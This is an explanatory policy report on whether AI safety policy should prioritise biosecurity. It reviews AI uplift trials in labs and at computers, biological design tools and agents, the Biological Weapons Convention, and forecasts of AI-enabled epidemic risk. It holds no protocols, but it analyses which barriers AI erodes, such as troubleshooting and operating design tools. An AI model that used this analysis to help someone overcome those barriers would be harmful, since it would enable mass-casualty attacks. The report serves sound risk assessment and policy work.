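# Should AI safety policy put biosecurity first, and what would a dual-use research policy look like?

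## What do biosecurity, dual-use research and AI uplift mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can speed up medicine and biology, and some of the same abilities might help someone make a dangerous pathogen (a microbe or virus that causes disease). That possibility raises two policy questions. Should AI safety policy put biosecurity ahead of other concerns, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems? AI safety policy here means the laws, company commitments and technical safeguards that aim to prevent serious harm from AI. And what would a sensible policy look like for dual-use research, which is legitimate science whose results could also be used to cause harm?

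The two questions are hard to answer separately, because the case for putting biosecurity first depends partly on how good the available policies are. How much priority a risk deserves depends on how likely and severe the harm is, and on whether anyone can reduce it without too much expense or disruption. If no available rule would help against a grave danger, funding research may do more good than legislating. A smaller danger with a cheap and effective control may deserve action sooner. The side effects of a policy also matter, because a clumsy rule would slow work on the vaccines and drugs that protect people from pandemics.

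### Biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research

Biosafety means measures against accidental infection or release in work with biological agents, such as gloves and ventilated cabinets that draw air away from the user. Biosecurity means measures against the deliberate misuse or theft of biological agents, knowledge and materials, such as background checks on staff who hold the freezer keys. The *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), from the World Health Organization (WHO), makes much the same distinction. It links biosafety to unintentional exposure, and biosecurity to loss, theft, misuse and unauthorised access.

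Biosafety and biosecurity overlap in daily practice. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) includes inventories, restricted access and staff training in both, and treats the two as a continuum. It also warns that in farming and conservation, "biosecurity" means keeping out invasive species. The distinction between biosafety and biosecurity matters to policy because biosecurity rules must work even when someone is lying, so they can't depend on cooperation the way biosafety rules can.

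Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results could also be used to cause serious harm. For example, health agencies track how influenza viruses change so that manufacturers can update the vaccine. Someone with bad intentions could in principle learn something from the same data, but stopping the work would be absurd. Because much of biology is dual-use in this loose sense, WHO also defines a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern", which someone could easily turn to harm with little or no modification. The narrower class matters to policy because a rule that covered everything with a conceivable misuse would cover much of medicine, so somebody has to judge which projects carry a serious danger.

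### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the internet and other ordinary resources. A chatbot that repeats a textbook paragraph gives no uplift to a person who could have found the paragraph with a search engine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, describes uplift studies as comparisons of this kind. It says researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks because a realistic trial could breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

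*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of one such task at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no experience of a wet lab (a laboratory for handling physical biological material) tried to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, a model from 2024. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished the task. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' results, but ten people are far too few to establish its size, and staff helped participants who got stuck. Some users also complained that the model's long answers slowed them down, so access may not help at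 every step.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for common standards in trials with human participants, lists several other, conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tied uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has seldom used the term, and when it has, it meant changes in performance from one model version to the next. A figure for uplift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who did the task and what the comparison group had. The concept matters for policy because restricting a model can prevent only the harm that the model would have added.

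### Kinds of AI system and ways to release them

A general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, handles many kinds of task through language and tools. A biological design tool is a specialised model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes and interactions of proteins and other molecules. A student might ask Claude why an experiment failed, while AlphaFold 3 is limited to these predictions but makes them better than a person could.

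The two kinds of system raise different worries. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought together more than 50 experts. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), sums up their view that general-purpose models may lower barriers for many people, while design tools may expand what skilled people can attempt. The difference matters to policy because a few large companies build the leading general-purpose models for the general public, whereas many scattered groups build design tools, mainly for specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries.

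The boundary between general-purpose models and specialised tools is becoming less clear. General-purpose models can now operate specialised tools on a user's behalf, so people without the relevant training can use those tools through ordinary conversation. Chan and colleagues also mention work in which Claude itself designed new proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests. A rule that covers only one kind of system may miss what people can do by combining the two.

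A second distinction, independent of the first, is how a model is released. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a partner, who can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Hosting also allows managed access, in which a developer gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the safety document for one of its 2026 models, describes such an arrangement, in which the public gets the model and the company can reserve the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users.

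An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, are available for anyone to download and run. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says these models widen access to research, but that nobody can contain them after release and other people can adapt them to bypass the built-in safeguards. This matters to policy because a developer can correct a misjudgement about a hosted model but cannot undo an open-weight release.

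### Why knowledge alone does not make a weapon

A person can understand a biological procedure without being able to carry it out. A biological weapon would take materials, some of them restricted by law, as well as equipment, hands-on skill and someone who wants to cause harm. The procedures are long, and they fail for reasons that no manual lists. Dealing with those failures takes what researchers call tacit knowledge, the practical sense, acquired over years at the bench, of when a result looks wrong and what to try next. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a lack of skill stops untrained people more often than a lack of knowledge does. They saw a small example while preparing their trial, when a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

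Access to materials is a weaker barrier to making biological weapons than nuclear ones. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is scarce and which governments track. Biological agents occur in nature and reproduce, and much of the equipment is common in ordinary laboratories. Preventing biological attacks therefore depends more on people lacking the skill or intent to carry them out.

The number of barriers matters because a project has to get past all of them. Suppose a project has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole project succeeds about 3% of the time. If an AI system makes one step certain and leaves the others unchanged, that rises to about 6%. If it raises the chance of success at every step to 80%, the project succeeds 33% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, since a competent team is good at most of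 them. Still, the example shows why better answers to factual questions might change little, while help with planning, troubleshooting and bench work together would change a lot. It also shows why imperfect safeguards can work if they apply to different steps.

Who uses the AI matters as much. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, but to remain short of skill and facilities. An organised group can pool its members' skills and facilities. An insider at a laboratory already has access that outsiders lack. A state is already so capable that its relative gain may be small, although even a modest gain could matter more for a state than for the others.

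Researchers disagree about how long the barriers will last. Chan and colleagues themselves cite others who think the field overrates tacit knowledge, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that current models can supply some of it. Laboratory robots may take over some of the manual work. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists warned against assuming either that impressive text from a model amounts to real-world capability or that today's bottlenecks will last.

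### Where policy can act

Governments and charities pay for much of the world's biology research, so they can set conditions before an experiment begins. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, announced in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the government would no longer support "dangerous gain-of-function research". This US term refers to work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society.

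AI developers control the next two points. They choose the training data and can leave out material on dangerous pathogens. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans. Developers also decide who can use the finished model and which requests it refuses. Several companies link these decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's own commitments or the law require stronger safeguards.

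DNA suppliers make DNA to order for hospitals, universities and industry. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before making the material. Suppliers look for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Chan and colleagues call synthesis the natural place for a safeguard because it is the step where a sequence becomes a physical molecule, whatever software produced it.

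Laboratories and their institutions can review risky projects, control access and keep inventories. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) reports that many journal editors voluntarily assess papers for possible misuse, but that there is no international standard for weighing the risks against the benefits. National regulators can turn voluntary practices into law and punish those who ignore them. In the United States, experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable found responsibility scattered across agencies and private companies.

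The last point is public-health defence, which limits the damage when prevention fails. It includes disease surveillance, vaccines, antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air. Much of this would also help against natural outbreaks, so its value does not depend on any forecast about AI. These measures can still work poorly. BioWatch, a US programme to detect biological agents in city air, raised so many false alarms over naturally occurring microbes that trust in it fell.

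### The Biological Weapons Convention

The main international rule is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of biological weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists the convention's terms in *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty's 189 member states agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else obtain them. They also agree to exchange equipment and information for peaceful purposes, so the treaty protects ordinary research as well as banning weapons.

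The Convention binds states. Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its own territory, so the Convention applies to companies and private individuals through national law. The rules for an AI developer or a DNA supplier therefore differ between countries.

No international body verifies compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. A member that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention* records one use of this procedure, by Russia in 2022 over a debunked claim about Ukraine, and notes that the Soviet Union and Iraq both ran weapons programmes in violation of the treaty. Members are supposed to declare relevant facilities and past programmes, but the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* reports that the vast majority have consistently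 failed to do so. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated over a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty but did not adopt one. Verification is difficult partly because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, so an inspector would have to judge what the machines are for as well as count them. Members have since returned to the question, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's brief *The Biological Weapons Convention* lists a verification mechanism among the issues before their working group.

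## How much does AI help people do dangerous biology?

General-purpose AI models help untrained people a lot with hard biology questions at a computer, but the evidence that they help such people in a wet lab is much weaker. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI completed the core tasks about as often as novices who had only the internet. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and so few people in either group succeeded that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. How well the result applies to current models depends on why the novices failed. Researchers who reviewed the participants' notebooks now think wrong advice from the models was part of the reason.

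### How an uplift trial works

The design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus an AI system. Everyone attempts the same task, and the researchers decide in advance what counts as success. Ideally, the judges don't know which group produced each result.

Random assignment matters because volunteers who chose to use the AI might also be more confident or better with technology, and their success would then look like uplift. The internet-only group matters because novices can learn a good deal from textbooks and videos. If 30% of people succeed with AI and 25% succeed without it, the uplift is five percentage points, however expert the AI's answers seemed. A trial also needs enough people to have adequate statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size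 if the effect is real. Power is low when the groups are small or when hardly anyone succeeds.

A benchmark is a different kind of test, a fixed set of questions that a model usually answers alone. A prominent example, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity research group SecureBio, has 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, with original photographs (Frontier Model Forum, *Latest from the FMF*). The Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, supported work on the test. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

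That score compares a model with experts, so it does not measure uplift, which compares two groups of people. The experts who wrote the questions had also already spotted the problem and described it in technical terms. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, ask a useful question about it, recognise a bad answer, and then do the work by hand. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the largest laboratory trial, compares a high benchmark score to memorising a driver's manual.

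Benchmarks are still useful because they are quick to run on every new model. Developers used to be able to rule out danger from a low score, since a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to bring a novice up to their level. But METR points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer do this. They can't tell from a high score how large the danger is, and only a trial with people can narrow that down.

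### The largest laboratory trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no hands-on laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half of them were in biological fields, so as a group they were less new to biology than to laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the best large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual filters for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

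The study had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks because together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught laboratory safety but no biology. Participants had to find their own methods and choose their own materials, and they could try as often as they liked.

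The trial by Hong and colleagues appears to be the laboratory study that the Frontier Model Forum had announced it was funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. Both organisations funded the trial, and its design matches the announced one, with novices in two groups and an internet-only control. AI companies therefore had an interest in the result, and each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. However, Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began and fixed their statistical plan before they knew who had been in which group, which left little room to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

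Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for this 1.4-point difference, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. As a ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

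The results on single tasks lean slightly the other way:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
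| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect. Growing cells comes closest to a clear result. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But that analysis excludes people who dropped out, and Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for testing several tasks, which makes a positive result by chance more likely. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

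Other results also suggest modest help. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the AI group. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because someone who completes an early step is more likely to complete the next. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

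The trial could have missed a real effect of AI because so few people finished the core tasks. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of people would finish with the internet and 40% with AI. Two groups of about 75 would have had a 90% chance of revealing a gap that wide. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from about 7% to 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to roughly 17%.

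So the trial is good evidence against the very large effect its planners had in mind, and weak evidence against a doubling. A doubling could matter a great deal to biosecurity or hardly at all, depending on how many people would try to cause harm and how many of them would fail at some other stage, such as getting the materials, which the trial supplied.

The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos adds little to this. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group succeeded, compared with one in the internet-only group. If AI made no difference, a split at least that favourable to the AI group would still occur about a quarter of the time. The results after a second attempt are also unclear. Romero-Severson and colleagues give a total of three successes for the internet-only group, but they also report that one person succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two.

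The pilot is more useful for its lessons about design. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, because people without AI could mostly manage it with some help from staff, which left little room for AI to improve the results. Hong and colleagues' task was too hard. A good test of uplift needs a task that some people in the control group can do but most can't, and it is hard to judge a task's difficulty before running the trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous segment, so that researchers can see where AI helps even if almost nobody finishes.

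### Tasks at a computer

The results look very different when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In the main result, novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

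The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95. Adjusted accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%. That is still a large effect, and the lower end of the interval is well above 1, but novices with AI got most of the answers wrong.

Novices with AI did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight sets. They scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5% without AI and 22% for expert virologists. They also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, since the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had what Zhang and colleagues call "ample time".

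The study has weaknesses that the laboratory trial avoided. Ten people without a scientific background did the question-and-answer sets, which make up six of the eight, alternating between working with AI and without it. This controls for differences in ability, because each person is compared with themselves, but ten people is a small sample. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. The effect is so large and consistent that these flaws probably don't account for it, but they do make its exact size uncertain.

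AI made no clear difference on one long task, for which both groups had received the published paper the task depended on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed most of AI's advantage, which would mean that much of AI's help on other tasks came from finding and interpreting the right information. This explanation is tentative because errors in the task materials and some refusals by the models also affected the results. Overall, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

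Trials by AI companies and by RAND have mostly tested written plans. The early trials found little benefit from AI. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 100 participants, in which access to GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet alone, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI. Later models helped more. Anthropic found notable gains among novices using Claude Opus 4, which contributed to its decision to release that model with stricter safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card (safety document) for Claude Mythos Preview that biologists with doctoral-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone when asked to plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

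That is a real change in two years, for trained people as well as novices, but it is a change in the quality of written plans. A grader can find mistakes in a plan but can't see how the person who wrote it would cope when cells die for no obvious reason.

### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation for the gap between the two sets of results is that laboratory work takes manual skill and typing doesn't, and Hong and colleagues found some support for this. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions. Over the weeks, people with AI also came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

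The two studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted right answers, while the main result of the laboratory trial counted only people who succeeded at all three core tasks, which is a much stricter measure. If success at each task were independent of the others, the AI group's success rates of 69%, 16% and 18% would have led to about 2% succeeding at all three. The actual figure was higher because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. But it was always going to be small, and when so few people succeed, one or two can reverse the result.

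A third explanation is that the models were wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, re-examines the trial's transcripts and notebooks. It focuses on assembling DNA, the one task at which the AI group did worse. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

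The notebooks are evidence against that reading. Many people asked for several materials, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people whose final attempt could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the 21% implied by the earlier count. Much of the failure happened at the computer, where the models often gave bad advice.

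This weakens the case that manual skill will protect the public for long, because developers can correct models' mistakes. Manual skill is still a barrier, though, since more than half of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Those 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, so 41% is probably too high an estimate for the others. Rodriguez and colleagues also present it as an upper estimate.

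The users were a limiting factor in both settings. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. The people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. On the computer tasks, the best models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Novices with AI were also overconfident, averaging about 45% when they said they were 100% confident. Overconfidence can delay a project with many steps by weeks, because an early mistake may not show until much later.

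### Do trials of 2025 models still tell us anything?

METR notes that companies released four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running. The participants' tools were out of date when the results appeared in February 2026, and several generations behind by the end of that year. It is therefore a serious objection that a null result for those models provides little evidence about current ones.

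There is good evidence that the models have improved at the relevant skills. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* presents a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score. The benchmarks range from solving problems at the lab bench to writing code for laboratory machines. Scores have risen clearly from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models score below older ones from the same company because they refuse more questions, and SecureBio counts refusals against the score. When SecureBio tested an unreleased model in 2026 with its biology filters off, the model beat every human expert on the group's knowledge tests.

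Rodriguez and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that misled participants in the trial, and that they handle badly written questions, which novices often ask, much better. If those errors caused some of the participants' failures, a repeat of the trial with current models should show more uplift.

It is hard to say how much more help newer models would give. The models available to the AI group in this trial included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists. Experts knew how well such models did on benchmarks and expected success to more than double, but it didn't. That is a reason for caution about making the same inference from higher scores on the same kinds of test. The Bio Capabilities Index shows that models know more and can do more at a computer, but it has no control group, so it can't show how much more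 a novice would achieve in a laboratory with their help.

Current models also have weaknesses that matter in laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a study by researchers at the company Gamow Labs, gave AI systems the records of 20 real projects up to the point of a decision and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The set of tasks is small, and the criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. A one-sentence hint often showed that the models had the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist can supply such a hint, but a novice usually can't. If this holds more widely, trained people will gain more from current models than novices do, but the laboratory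 trials so far have tested only novices.

Working scientists also report that they use AI a great deal but find it less helpful with laboratory experiments than with other parts of research, according to a survey-based report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Developers are aware of this gap, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks built on raw data from routine work, because tests that use the tidy images in published papers may not capture how ambiguous ordinary results are.

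The 2025 trial tested AI models that few people would now choose, but its figure for the internet-only group is still informative because websites and videos have changed much less. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI. They now know that about 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks in eight weeks and that more than half learned to grow human cells, which many had thought required a teacher. The evidence doesn't support treating the null result as an estimate for the models of late 2026, or treating a benchmark score as proof of large uplift. A new trial would most likely find more uplift than the 2025 trial did, but how much is a guess.

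Repeating the trial is the obvious way to find out. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major biology benchmark, and METR proposes running a new one every six months or so to check what the benchmarks seem to show. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. The main constraint is the shortage of people who can run such a study, which took four of them more than a year. Results from a six-monthly cycle may also arrive after a model is released. METR accepts that the cycle therefore suits only releases that a company can partly reverse, by tightening the safeguards on a hosted model if the results are worrying. A company can't do this with an open-weight model, so the trial would need to finish before the release.

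### What biological design tools add

The trials above tested chatbots. Biological design tools have different uses, and a person who has never grown a cell would not know what to do with one. These tools can predict the shapes of proteins, estimate whether a mutation will do damage, suggest improvements to an existing protein and learn from test results, and generate new proteins, genes or longer stretches of DNA.

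AI has produced impressive results in medicine and basic research. Chan and colleagues report that AlphaProteo, a tool for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, designed some that attach 3 to 300 times as tightly as those from earlier methods. Drugs and diagnostic tests often work by attaching to a target. Researchers have also used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory.

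Predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a protein, which is much easier than designing a working organism, and designing a dangerous organism would be harder again. A new sequence is not dangerous just because it is new. Chan and colleagues write that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory, and that the viable genomes from Evo 2 stayed close to known natural sequences. They also think the gap between a design and a physical result is shrinking as the tools improve and laboratories automate more of their testing.

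Using these tools well takes expertise in both biology and computing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists what a user may have to do: choose the right tool, prepare the data, write code, run the program from the command line, interpret technical output and feed it into the next tool. Someone then has to make the design and test it, so even excellent candidates are of little use to a person who can't tell whether any of them work.

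General-purpose models have not made the specialised tools redundant. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a comparison in which broad models of DNA did worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene will be. Further training on the task may close that gap. For now, the best results come from using a general model and a specialised tool together, so the most important factor is how easily the model can operate the tool.

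### When AI agents operate the tools

An AI agent plans a task in several steps and carries it out by running other software. Agents can do much of the work that used to require a computing background. Based on expert interviews, NTI reports that coding agents have made biological tools easier to use than the dedicated scientific agents of mid-2025 did, and that they can also write new tools. NTI also heard complaints that safeguards often get in the way of legitimate work, and some experts had noticed developers becoming slower to connect their models to biological tools, possibly out of caution.

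SecureBio compared AI agents with people who hold doctorates in biology and can program. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the agents consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but had more mixed results on work that called for creativity. Some of this ability extends to physical lab work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which code from an OpenAI model correctly directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Such a robot replaces some of the manual skill that the novices in Boston lacked, at least for people who have access to one and can keep it running.

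Claude has designed new proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests, which is a good example of AI's benign use in biology. Chan and colleagues report that the model designed them autonomously. They also describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents for gene editing that helped junior researchers plan experiments and carry them out successfully.

A protein design is more useful to someone who can test it. Suppose, for illustration, that each design has an independent 10% chance of working. A laboratory that tests 20 of them has about an 88% chance of finding at least one that works, while someone who can't run the tests can't tell which ones, if any, work. A successful design is therefore evidence of what a model can do, but measuring uplift requires a control group. A protein that attaches to a target is also a common starting point for a medicine and is many steps away from any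 weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum worries that testing a model and a tool separately can miss what an agent could do with both. It cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which agents could already choose suitable biological tools and begin to operate them.

However, the Forum's brief is preliminary. It draws on the judgement of experts, many of them at the Forum's own member companies, and most of its claims are about what agents may do in future. It contains no trial comparing people with and without an agent on the same design task. Such a trial would need a harmless target, a control group with access to the same tools, and a laboratory to test the results. It would also have to include people with some training, since they are the most likely to know what to do with a design.

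## How does biological risk compare with other risks from AI?

There is a strong case that a biological attack is the worst thing a small group could do with AI's help, because a contagious agent could kill millions of people and nobody could recall it. The case that biological weapons are the worst risk from AI overall is weaker, because the evidence on cyberattack is firmer, with AI models already able to find and exploit flaws in real software, and because a loss of control over AI systems could do at least as much damage as an epidemic. Ranking the three risks depends on a few numbers that nobody knows well.

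### Criteria for comparing risks

Comparing biological risk with other risks from AI requires at least five criteria. Probability is the chance that the harm happens in a given period, and severity is how bad it would be. AI's contribution is how much of the danger exists only because of AI. Reversibility is how far people can stop or repair the harm once it has begun. Strength of evidence is how much people know about the other four.

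Probability, severity and AI's contribution combine into a single figure, the added risk:

added risk = (probability with AI − probability without AI) × loss

Suppose an epidemic would kill a million people, and AI raises its yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. That increase adds 1,000 expected deaths a year (0.1% of a million). This is an average over many possible years, nearly all with no deaths from such an epidemic and a very few with a million.

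Subtracting the risk that would exist without AI affects the three main dangers differently. Losing control of AI systems is impossible without AI, so all of that risk is added risk. Criminals and governments were breaking into computers before AI could help them, so many of the losses from cyberattacks would happen anyway and only the increase counts. People could also start an epidemic without AI, by accident or on purpose, but large epidemics of that kind are very rare, if they have happened at all, so there is less to subtract than for cyberattacks.

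The formula leaves out reversibility. A country can absorb a hundred separate losses and improve its defences after each one, but it may not recover from a single loss of the same total size. The formula also treats a guess and a measurement alike. A risk can be high even when the evidence for it is weak. If two equally credible experts put a yearly risk at 0.1% and 10%, the average is about 5%, and almost all of that comes from the higher estimate. This is a good reason to investigate a severe danger and take cheap precautions against it. But the same reasoning would put any sufficiently frightening guess at the top of the list, so it can't settle a ranking by itself.

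Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. At the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, one participant pointed out that research guiding policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

### What forecasters expect

The main estimates of biological risk come from the Forecasting Research Institute. For its survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

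*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of results from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, so it includes whatever help from AI they expected by then.

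Most of the experts thought AI would not match that team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Read literally, their answers then implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. The median was again 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader, also covering outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion and explicitly including laboratory accidents. Perhaps the test result worried people less once it had happened, or some of them hadn't heard of it, or the two groups differed. In any case, the 1.5% is a doubtful guide to what forecasters now believe.

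Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the second group put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as much.

Sixty-five of the 77 forecasters answered again three months later, after learning that AI had not measurably helped novices in a laboratory trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's result, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The small change is reasonable because the trial tested one of several barriers. The forecasters answered before the November 2026 re-examination, which made the trial's result less reassuring.

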